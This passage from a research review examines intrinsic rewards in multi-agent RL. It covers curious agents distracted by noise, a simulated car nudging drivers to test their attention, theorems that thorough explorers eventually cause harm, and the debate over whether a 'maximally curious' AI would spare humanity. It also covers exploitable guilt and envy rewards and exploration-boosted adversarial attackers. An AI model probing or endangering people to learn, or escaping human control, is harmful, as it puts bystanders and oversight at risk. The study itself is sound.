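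The table shows how well each observer learned to predict the spheres, relative to a baseline observer that turned at random, which scores 1. The last column counts the lifelike behaviours for which the observer looked at the random spheres in the noisy room clearly more than the baseline did.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |
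| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Learning progress, short memory | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress, long memory | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |

An observer driven by prediction error thus learned less about its neighbours than one that looked around at random. Disagreement should vanish once all the models have learned the same thing, but they never agreed on a prediction for the random spheres. When the observer that compared old and new models had a short memory, the two were usually too similar to produce a useful signal, and it showed no clear preference in seven of eight cases. With a long memory, it turned to the lifelike spheres early and looked at them less as its predictions improved.

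The averages for the long-memory method are uncertain, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, and the plotted results come from the best five of ten training runs. The observer also received the exact positions of the spheres in view, which a robot would have to work out from camera images. Most importantly, the spheres followed fixed programs. Kim and colleagues propose future work on a room in which every agent is curious and learning.

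### When curiosity pulls a team apart

In a team, each agent's curiosity reward depends on what that agent has already seen. Suppose two robots have to carry a table together, and each earns a task reward of 1 when they succeed. One has never been in the attic and would earn a curiosity reward of 1.5 for going there. If it goes, it gains 0.5 compared with carrying the table, while its partner loses 1 because it can't carry the table alone.

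In *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson warn of such diverging incentives. They add that when something unexpected happens, it may be unclear which agent caused it and so should repeat its action.

In one experiment, four predators trained to hunt on a grid 41 cells high and 10 wide, where each predator saw only the five-by-five area around it. Predators caught an animal by surrounding it, using the walls where possible. An animal in the valley was worth 5 points and one on the mountain 10, but half of the predators' upward moves failed. The episode ended with the first catch, so a team that settled for the valley animal gave up the larger reward.

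Across eight training runs, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states made the predators learn faster but then kept them from finding the best policy. The researchers gave all four predators the same bonus, based on whichever of them was most uncertain, so diverging incentives can't explain this result. The more likely cause is unreliable estimates of uncertainty. These came from networks that kept changing during training, so a predator could still earn a bonus when its behaviour should have settled.

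Böhmer and colleagues then added a central agent that saw the whole grid and controlled all four predators in half of the training episodes. Only this agent received the bonus. The predators learned from both its experience and their own, using only the task reward, and the researchers discarded the central agent after training. The predators learned even faster and reached the best policy. Some of the improvement probably came from the central agent's full view of the grid, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of withholding the bonus from the predators.

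### Rewarding what agents can only do together

Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior*, kept the bonus but changed what it pays for. Opening a bottle takes one hand to hold the base and another to twist the cap. Holding alone does nothing, and twisting alone turns the whole bottle. Their reward pays for effects that one agent's action followed by the other's would not produce:

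r_int = ‖s' − f_B(f_A(s, a_A), a_B)‖

The model f_A predicts how agent A's action would affect the objects if A acted alone, and f_B does the same for B. Suppose the two models together predict that a heavy bar will rise by 5 cm, but it rises by 25 cm because both arms lift at once. The reward is the 20 cm difference. The researchers trained f_A and f_B beforehand on random actions by a single agent and then left them unchanged, so the reward for lifting together doesn't fade as the pair gets better at it.

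They tested this on six simulated tasks that need two agents, such as lifting the bar, turning a corkscrew and passing a football before scoring. The agents earned a task reward only for success. With the joint-effect bonus, they needed as few as one-fifth as many attempts as with the task reward alone. Two agents trained separately to seek surprises did poorly. Adding an ordinary surprise bonus for the pair to the task reward gave worse results than no bonus, mainly because the pair learned to exploit errors in its prediction model instead of working together.

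When the researchers removed the task reward, the agents still acted jointly but not in ways that solved the task. The bonus therefore helps agents discover cooperation but does not determine what they cooperate on. A single policy also chose both agents' actions from a set of skills the researchers had designed by hand. Agents that learned separately would find it harder to coordinate.

### What newer work on teams reports

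Sharing information about what teammates have explored can help, but no single way of sharing it suits every task. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that coordinated bonuses could beat individual ones in a grid world and a *Doom*-based game, and that the best form of coordination differed between tasks. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) reviews earlier experiments and reports that joint curiosity gave similar results to individual curiosity but was more stable.

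Agents are still usually given individual bonuses because the number of possible joint observations grows quickly with the size of the team. As a result, according to *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), agents explore the same places and take longer to discover coordinated behaviour. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (2025) tries a simple correction, in which a state stops counting as new for any agent once a set number of agents have visited it.

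It is also difficult to choose how much weight to give the bonus. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nearly all methods use the same weight for every agent throughout training, without checking whether each agent's bonus is reliable. An agent whose model predicts poorly because of a teammate's behaviour is then pushed to explore as strongly as one whose model works well. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) likewise says that added bonuses are often "brittle to tune". *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) notes that many methods rely on central training signals or a view of the whole environment, which agents acting on their own don't have. These papers are arguing for their own methods, but their criticisms of earlier ones agree with what Böhmer and colleagues found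 in the predator game.

### Which remedies survive a neighbour that adapts?

Learning progress is one of three main ways to stop paying for randomness. Another is to estimate the randomness and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict both the next state and how far the outcome would typically stray from that prediction. The reward is

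r_int = (prediction error)² − η · (predicted variance)

where η is a weight. In grid worlds of four and six rooms with a television that the agent could switch, agents with this reward explored widely while ordinary curious agents got stuck. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

Both remedies work for a source of noise that never changes. To see what happens when a neighbour adapts, suppose it moves one metre left or right at every step. The table gives average rewards in square metres, with η = 1. For a neighbour that has just changed its behaviour, it shows prediction error and error minus variance before the observer's model adjusts, and learning progress as the improvement after the model has adjusted.

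| Neighbour's behaviour | Prediction error | Learning progress | Error minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, already learned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, already learned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes from always left to random | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes from random to always left | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for learning progress earns reward when a neighbour switches habits and again when it switches back, which is reasonable because there is something new to learn each time. But if the neighbour kept switching between the same two habits, the agent would keep earning reward for relearning them, even if it gained nothing lasting.

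Subtracting the predicted variance from the squared error gives the observer a bonus when its neighbour becomes erratic but none when the neighbour settles into a habit, because the model at first treats the new regularity as noise. The reward then turns negative while the model learns the habit, which would give the observer a reason to look away just as its neighbour became predictable. Halfway through, when the model assigns a left move a probability of 75%, the squared error is 0.25 and the predicted variance is 0.75, so the reward is −0.5.

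Jarrett and colleagues take a third approach, rewarding the agent for outcomes it cannot explain even in hindsight. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which explains the loss. Their method learns a summary of each outcome's unpredictable part and uses it as an extra input to the prediction. The method also requires this summary to be independent of the current state and action, to keep it from simply containing the answer. The reward is the remaining prediction error plus a term for any failure of that independence, and ideally it falls to zero even in a random world. They report better exploration in difficult Atari games that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action.

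If a neighbour follows radio instructions, the summary could represent the instruction, and the observer would stop earning a reward for not having heard it. But the method assumes that a fixed rule connects the state, the action and the hidden information to the outcome. If the neighbour learns to respond differently to the same instruction, the rule changes, and the observer earns the reward again until it has learned the new rule.

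*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) rewards an agent for how much an observation changes its estimate of the hidden state of the world. In simulated mazes, noise hindered these agents less than it hindered agents rewarded for prediction error. A neighbour whose private information changed at every step might still trap such an agent, because each observation would change its estimate again.

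In principle, learning progress and hindsight should cope with a neighbour that learns and eventually stops changing, but not with one that keeps changing. This is still only a prediction from the formulas, because the neighbours in Kim and colleagues' work followed scripts, and the experiments with variance, hindsight and hidden states were designed for a single agent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) continues the work on learning progress, again with random noise as the problem to solve.

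### Wasted effort is not yet harm to others

The agent in front of the television mostly harms itself, because it reaches its goal later or not at all. In a team, the other agents lose out too. When the predators fail to catch the mountain animal, all four go without the larger reward, including any that did their part. Böhmer and colleagues report only the team's results, so it is unknown whether the bonus led some predators to hold back the rest.

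None of these experiments measured how a curious agent affects bystanders. Kim and colleagues' observer could not have affected them much, since it only turned its gaze. The closest it came was making a sphere hide by watching it, but the sphere had no goal for the observer to disrupt.

The reward formulas do give a reason to look for harm. Prediction-error rewards favour unpredictable responses whatever their cause, so an agent that could block or jostle a neighbour might learn to do so for the same reason that the agent in the maze changed channels. An agent might also probe people to learn about them, and a rival could deliberately exploit its attraction to unpredictable responses. *MIR* (2025) rewards an agent when its teammates' observations become novel, which may help a team explore, but rearranging the furniture around a bystander would also make that person's observations novel.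 The bonus for joint effects doesn't separate useful effects from harmful ones either. Two robots would earn it for wedging a door shut together, which neither could do alone, just as two robots do for lifting a bar.

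## Can seeking information about other agents put them at risk?

Seeking information about other agents can put them at risk when the quickest way to learn about them is to provoke a reaction. In the clearest example, a simulated self-driving car edged towards a human driver's lane to find out whether the driver was paying attention. The drivers were using a simulator, so they were not harmed. For more capable agents, the only evidence is theorems and arguments.

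### What a car learns by testing a driver

Suppose a self-driving car earns a reward for information gain and considers a nearby driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It then edges towards the driver's lane. An attentive driver would slow down 90% of the time, and a distracted one 10% of the time. If the driver slows down, the car's belief moves to 90% attentive, which leaves an uncertainty of

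−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The car has gained about 0.53 bits of information. If the driver doesn't slow down, the car becomes 90% confident that they are distracted and gains the same amount.

A second nudge would provide only about 0.21 bits of information on average, and later nudges would provide less and less. A reward for prediction error would never fade completely, because even an attentive driver ignores one nudge in ten.

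Information gain therefore rewards the car for testing each driver a few times but not indefinitely. It also favours actions that the two kinds of driver would respond to differently. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds may carry on as before, and the car learns nothing.

### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a simulated car on this principle. At every step, the car predicts how an attentive and a distracted driver would each respond to its possible manoeuvres, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward:

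r = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal

Here bₜ is the car's belief about the driver at time t, so the first two terms are the information gain. The last term is a weight λ times an ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions. The researchers kept this term in the objective "as a measure of safety" and chose λ by experiment.

The experiments covered three situations. On a highway, the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it or braked in front of a driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward to see whether the other driver would slow down. These manoeuvres resulted from planning with this reward and were not programmed by hand. A comparison car without the information term stayed in its lane or waited at the intersection, and updated its belief about the other driver from whatever it happened to see.

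Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against both cars in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They paid attention to the road in half the conditions and played a game on a phone in the other half. The probing car identified attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than the passive one. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The differences were highly statistically significant, but the tests probably counted many moments from the same drive, which would make the sample seem much larger than eight people.

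The car in the study created simulated risk to get information, but nobody was in physical danger. A distracted driver may not react when the car nudges in, so the gap between the two cars can shrink. The manoeuvre is therefore most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is meant to identify. Sadigh and colleagues measured how accurate the car's beliefs were but did not report how often the cars collided.

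The safety term did affect the car's behaviour. When the drivers were distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the intersection. An example with invented numbers shows why the car might probe first and retreat later. Suppose a nudge has a 4% chance of causing a collision if the driver is distracted and no chance otherwise, and a collision lowers the score by 10 after weighting. Staying in lane scores zero.

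| Belief that the driver is distracted | Expected information gain | Expected collision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.15 |

The car nudges when its estimate of the driver's attention is uncertain and stops once it classifies the driver as distracted. By then, a distracted driver has already faced one nudge. If the collision penalty were halved, the car would nudge again even after classifying the driver as distracted, so the driver's safety depends on the penalty the designer chose.

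The risk also depends on the model of the driver. Sadigh and colleagues simulated a distracted driver as one with less reason to avoid collisions, and assumed that drivers know the car's plan in advance. But someone looking at a phone may not have seen the car at all. The researchers acknowledge that their driver models may be inaccurate, that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

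### When the test changes the driver

Later work has kept this approach. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People*, report that probing also made driving more efficient. Their car could use the same kind of driver model to get a person to change lanes or go first at an intersection. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) again found that probing had an advantage over passive learning in simulation, but still assumed that the driver's underlying preferences stay fixed.

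A self-driving car can reduce its uncertainty about a driver by changing how the driver behaves. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a lane merge in which the car is unsure whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The car's first probing move makes "aggressive" look more likely. The driver then adjusts their speed, the car probes further, and the driver yields, which makes "cooperative" the most likely category. The paper presents this as both learning about the driver and influencing their intention to yield. The driver may have yielded because the car was pushing in, rather than because they are cooperative by temperament, but the car's uncertainty falls in either case.

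### Agents that seek only knowledge

The driving reward of Sadigh and colleagues' car limited its probing, but theorists have also studied agents whose only goal is to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two such knowledge-seeking agents. Each assigns probabilities to a very large class of possible worlds and plans up to some future time. The entropy-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau introduced in 2011, tries to receive observations that it considered improbable. The information-seeking agent, which he and colleagues introduced in 2013, tries to change its beliefs about which world it is in.

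The two objectives are the same in a world without randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that when there is randomness, noise distracts only the entropy-seeking agent, which is the noisy TV problem again.

The information-seeking agent could still collect a lot of useless information. Sadigh and colleagues' car earned information reward only for learning whether the driver was attentive, which is worth at most 1 bit. If the reward covered everything about the driver, finding out which of eight equally likely radio stations was playing would earn 3 bits. Bits measure how much an agent has learned, regardless of whether anyone needs to know it. An agent rewarded for all information therefore has a reason to watch and test people far more than any task requires.

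A pure knowledge-seeker also has no collision cost. Without that column, the car in the table would nudge the driver in both rows. It would have some reason to preserve itself, because a wrecked car can't learn anything more, but it would have reason to preserve the driver only if it could still learn from the driver.

### Why thorough exploration tries everything

An agent can be dangerous in a similar way even if it isn't rewarded for information. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that pursue an ordinary reward but explore thoroughly enough to be "asymptotically optimal". In the strong version, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position, whatever computable world it is in. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard by getting as much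 reward as the trap allows.

Their main theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than negligible probability.

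The proof is roughly an argument by contradiction. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button nine times and will never press it again, although it keeps getting the chance. Everything it has seen is consistent with a computable world in which the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. In that world, it would never get that reward, which contradicts the guarantee that it does well in every computable world. It must therefore press a tenth time and, by the same reasoning, an eleventh, and so on. If each press has at least a 1% chance of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of avoiding one for 500 presses is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it falls towards zero as the presses continue.

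One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could not be sure he wasn't missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. That assumption fails when a mistake can kill a driver. Cohen and colleagues concentrate on the agent's own destruction, but their theorem covers any event that can be defined by what the agent does and observes, including a visible injury to a bystander. The agent will eventually cause the injury, or see it happen for some other reason, unless the injury becomes inaccessible, for example because the bystander moves away or someone removes the agent's ability to do harm.

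The result holds over infinite time and gives no estimate of how long the harm would take. It also applies only to agents with the guarantee, which ordinary trained systems don't have. The Thompson Sampling Agent, BayesExp and Inq are theoretical agents that do. BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to gain enough information. They explore less often as there is less left to learn, but still often enough for the theorem to apply.

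An agent that weighs what it expects to lose by exploring can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always take a reward of ½, or try another action that may one day start to give a reward of 1. If that action has just failed at step 100, trying it again has an expected value of at most about 0.46, which is less than ½, so the agent gives up. By giving up, it may miss something better, but it also avoids trying everything. The theorem is a reason to be wary of requiring an agent to eventually find the best behaviour in every possible world. A curiosity reward that fades early may be less dangerous than such a requirement.

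Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person, so exploration is only as safe as the mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

### Would a curious AI protect people because they are interesting?

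When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI was probably the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

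The blogger Scott Alexander replied that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this usually turns out badly for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might learn enough from dissecting a few thousand people to run simulations that use few resources instead. And once it had learned all it could about human flourishing, it could move on to something else.

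According to these replies, people are interesting, but that would not protect them. An agent can try to keep someone alive without regard for how they live. The game character, for example, healed the player only enough to keep them alive and helpless.

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Developers could reward it for exploring jungles and distant moons, but it might learn to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which would produce the same behaviour in training. A powerful AI could later achieve that goal by destroying the solar system, since empty space would leave it nothing to be uncertain about.

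Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to stop. Musk has since rejected that premise, saying in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't think humans would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. If Musk is right, people can influence only the AI's values, and Alexander's safeguard would eventually fail too, but that would not make curiosity a good value to choose.

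The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees. Patel also asked why an AI wouldn't prefer to turn humans into something more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only slightly more robots, all much alike, and would lose the information humanity holds. He added that these were probabilities, not certainties.

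Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that an AI bored by identical robots could make them different. Musk had compared humans with rocks, when the relevant comparison is with everything else an AI could make from the same resources. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about an AI that values truth, arguing that happy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths.

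Mowshowitz also separates two goals that Musk treats as one, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. These goals would lead an AI to treat people differently. Suppose a person moves to one of four rooms at random every hour. An AI that wants as little uncertainty as possible could lock them in one room, which would reduce its uncertainty about where they are from 2 bits to zero and keep it there. An AI rewarded with 2 bits each time it finds out where the person has gone would lose that reward by locking the door, so it would leave the door open. It might even chase the person from room to room to collect the reward more often. Musk's argument has some force for the second AI, but neither AI has any reason to care what the person wants.

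No experiment has tested the argument on an AI that could do either of these things. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' curious observer. It turned to the lifelike spheres early on, as Musk might have predicted, but looked at them less as it learned, which was Alexander's worry.

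## Can intrinsic rewards be exploited, or used to attack other agents?

Intrinsic rewards can leave an agent open to exploitation and can make an attacker more effective. The evidence of exploitation comes mostly from social rewards, such as a penalty for earning more than others. For curiosity and empowerment, the risk is mainly inferred from their formulas. The evidence on attacks is more direct. In one simulated game, a bonus for exploring raised an attacker's success rate from about 60% to 84%.

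### Distracting a curious agent, cornering an empowered one

A rival can distract a curious agent just by acting randomly, like the noisy TV. Suppose a guard robot earns 1 point for catching an intruder at the back door and 0.1 points for each bit of surprise. An accomplice stands at the front door and makes one of eight gestures at random at every step. Each gesture gives the guard 3 bits of surprise, or 0.3 points, no matter how long it has been watching. Four gestures earn it 1.2 points, more than the catch, so it stays at the front. If the guard were rewarded for information gain instead, the accomplice would have to keep changing its behavior so that the guard always had something new to learn.

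A rival can keep an empowerment-seeking agent away from a place by reducing the agent's options there. Suppose food worth 1 point lies in a corridor beside a junction, and the agent loses 1 point for every bit of empowerment it gives up by entering the corridor. At the junction it can stay put or move in four directions, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the corridor it has three options, or 1.58 bits, so it enters, losing 0.74 points and gaining 1 from the food. If a rival stands just beyond the food, the agent would have only two options in the corridor, or 1 bit. It would now lose 1.32 points by entering, so it leaves the food to the rival even though it could still take it.

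These results come from calculations rather than experiments, and they assume that the agent still acts on its intrinsic reward when it meets the rival. If the designers used the reward only during training, the agent no longer gets a reward for watching gestures, though it may still watch them out of habit. The adversarial game characters restricted a player's options, but the researchers controlled that player, so those experiments don't show how an empowerment-seeking agent would respond.

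### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of fairness from economics. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others earn more than agent i, and the second when they earn less. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. Because agents collect apples at different times, the program compares running totals that gradually fade.

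Guilt leads an agent to cooperate only if enough of the others cooperate too. Suppose an agent gets 3 points in the short term by acting selfishly and 1 by cooperating. The table shows what a guilty agent earns in a group of five, with β = 2 and no envy.

| Cooperators among the other four | Reward for acting selfishly | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
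| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

The agent gains by cooperating only if at least three of the others cooperate. Among four selfish agents, it incurs no guilt penalty because none of them has less than it does. Hughes and colleagues make a similar argument for large groups.

Hughes and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. In *Cleanup*, the river-cleaning game, groups of five guilty agents did well, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. But guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it. They conclude that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", citing the need for a uniformly guilty group.

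That evidence is indirect. Cooperation could fail in a mixed group because selfish agents benefit from the guilty agents' cleaning at their expense, or because the guilty agents stop cleaning, as the table predicts. Only the first case is exploitation. The study's measures, such as total reward, equality and the amount of waste cleaned, describe the whole group, so they don't show how much a guilty agent lost to selfish neighbours.

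A smaller experiment shows more directly what a guilty agent will give up. Two players sat in separate rooms, and the one whose room held all the apples could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even though doing so could only reduce their own supply. A rival that could hide its earnings would look poor, which would give a guilty agent a reason to hand over more.

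Envy can work when fewer agents have it. In *Harvest*, a single envious agent among four ordinary ones was enough to keep the apple supply from running out, because it fined agents that took too much. Suppose the envious agent and three others have 6 points each and a fifth agent has 14. With α = 5, the setting that worked best, the envious agent's reward is 6 − (5/4) · 8 = −4. If it spends 1 point to fine the leader 50, it has 5 points and trails only the three others, by 1 point each. Its reward rises to 5 − (5/4) · 3 = 1.25, while the group loses 51 points in total.

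Hughes and colleagues call this way of securing cooperation "grossly inefficient" because so much of the group's reward went on fines. In another two-room game, an envious agent pressed a button that removed the other player's remaining apples, even though it gained no apples by doing so. Envy can protect an agent from exploitation, but it also gives the agent a reason to harm anyone better off, including those who have taken nothing from it.

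### Moral rewards in mixed company

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired agents that had several kinds of moral reward with selfish ones. They warn that giving every agent the same morality risks creating societies with "exploitative and/or defenseless behavior". They trained pairs of learners over 10,000 rounds of three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 2 each, and if only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4.

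The reward definitions alone show which agents a permanent defector could exploit. The table gives each agent's reward for one round against such a defector.

| Agent, and what it earns reward for | If it cooperates | If it defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own points | 1 | 2 | Defect |
| Utilitarian: both players' points | 5 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Deontological: loses 5 for defecting on someone who has just cooperated | 0 | 0 | Neither |
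| Equality: equal points | 0.4 | 1 | Defect |
| Kindness: 5 for cooperating | 5 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Kindness and equality, equally weighted | 0.7 | 0.5 | Cooperate |

Against a defector, the kind agent and the utilitarian keep cooperating, so they each get 1 point a round while the defector gets 4. The utilitarian is doing well by its own standard, because the pair's total is higher than if both defected. The equality agent protects itself by matching its partner, but mixing an equal amount of kindness into its reward removes that protection.

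A selfish partner could also exploit the deontological agent by alternating between cooperation and defection. Each time the partner cooperates, the agent must cooperate in the next round to avoid the penalty, and the partner can defect in that round and get 4 points. If the agent also cooperates when its rule leaves it free to choose, the partner averages 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. If the agent defects in those rounds, the partner averages only 2.5, less than it would get from steady cooperation.

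Whether a prosocial agent gets exploited also depends on the game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 survey, reports earlier work in which learners were more likely to converge when just one of the two players was prosocial. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes prosocial rewards helping learners in Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so a selfish player has no reason to exploit a cooperator. A player who reliably cooperates also removes the partner's main risk in cooperating.

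Training can also leave an agent exploitable. According to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), when all agents in a group care equally about the others, some often give up on their own task and work for the shared reward. They keep doing this even when the group's make-up changes radically. Such an agent would keep cleaning the river no matter who was eating the apples. Agents trained in groups with varied social preferences learned behaviour that generalised better.

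In larger groups, agents may be able to avoid those that exploit them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations of 16 learners in which each agent chose a partner every round after seeing everyone's last move. Besides selfish and prosocial agents, they included four antisocial types. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. One antisocial type earned 5 points for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated, so it had the most to gain among the most cooperative partners.

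Tennant and colleagues found that certain moral types steered selfish agents towards cooperation. Part of the reason may be that a selfish agent has to look cooperative to be chosen as a partner. They cite earlier work in which partner choice led even a purely selfish population to cooperate, so the moral rewards may not be the only cause. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) likewise finds that selfish, short-sighted learners can avoid settling into permanent defection if some of them learn faster than others. Results from pairs of agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how a population behaves.

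### Attackers that explore

An attacker can use its own intrinsic reward to find another agent's weaknesses. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method, called the Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy. The victim has finished training and no longer learns. The attacker cannot see the victim's internal workings or training reward, and earns its own task reward by making the victim fail.

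Earlier attackers explored by adding random noise to their actions, and often settled on a mediocre attack. Zheng and colleagues instead gave the attacker one of four bonuses. The first rewards visiting many different states, and the second rewards reaching states unlike any reached so far in training. The third rewards drawing the victim towards a state where the victim is likely to fail, and the fourth rewards behaving differently from the attacker's own earlier versions.

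The bonus for unfamiliar states was tested in two games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line within 500 time steps. The blocker succeeded in 83.91% of episodes with the bonus, compared with 59.64% with the earlier method. In the other, a penalty shootout, the bonus raised the goalkeeper's success rate from 47.02% to 56.96%. The goalkeeper had to stay in a small area in front of the goal, which left it less to explore.

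The earlier blocker had learned to collapse on the ground, which sometimes made the runner fail without any contact. The new one moved to intercept the runner and knocked it over. Stopping the runner is the blocker's goal in the game, so some of the improvement may come from better play rather than from finding a peculiar weakness in the runner.

The bonus has two parts, one for putting the attacker in unfamiliar states and one for putting the victim in them. When the researchers set the weight on the victim's part to zero, the success rate fell back to about 60%. They credit the attacker's part for the improvement, but under their formula that part was still in place at this setting. The improvement therefore seems to have come from rewarding states that were unfamiliar to the victim.

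Attackers can also pursue their own bonuses at the expense of the attack. In 13 further tasks, the attacker slightly altered the sensor readings of a single robot. In one of these, the robot had to walk through a four-room maze, where it normally scored 0.91. The earlier attack reduced this to 0.34, but an attacker with the bonus for drawing the victim towards failure reduced it only to 0.74. When the program lowered the weight on the bonus each time the attack became less effective, the score fell to 0.22. Across the nine tasks in which the robot was rewarded only for reaching a goal, the average score was 0.97 without an attack, 0.40 under the earlier attack and 0.21 under the new attack with this adjustment.

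Zheng and colleagues also attacked two kinds of defended robots. Some had trained against attackers, and others had learned to act almost the same when their sensor readings changed slightly. The table shows the average scores of robots with WocaR, a defence of the second kind that the researchers considered the best available.

| Robot | No attack | Earlier attack | Most effective of the four bonuses |
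|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,616 | 1,850 | 1,646 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,156 | 2,871 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 |

The new attacks reduced the scores by 34% to 54%, but the earlier attack had already achieved most of that reduction. The last column also shows the best of four attempts, while the earlier attack had only one. This fairly represents what a determined attacker could do, but it overstates the advantage of any single bonus. A defence that stopped attacks using one bonus often failed against attacks using another. These tests cover only altered sensor readings, so they don't show whether a defended runner could get past the blocker.

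In all these experiments, the attacker's task is to make the victim fail. The harm comes from that task, and the bonus makes the attacker better at it. The victims had ordinary task rewards, so avoiding intrinsic rewards would not have protected them. They also couldn't adapt, whereas a runner that kept learning might find a way around the blocker.

### Agents that can reward each other

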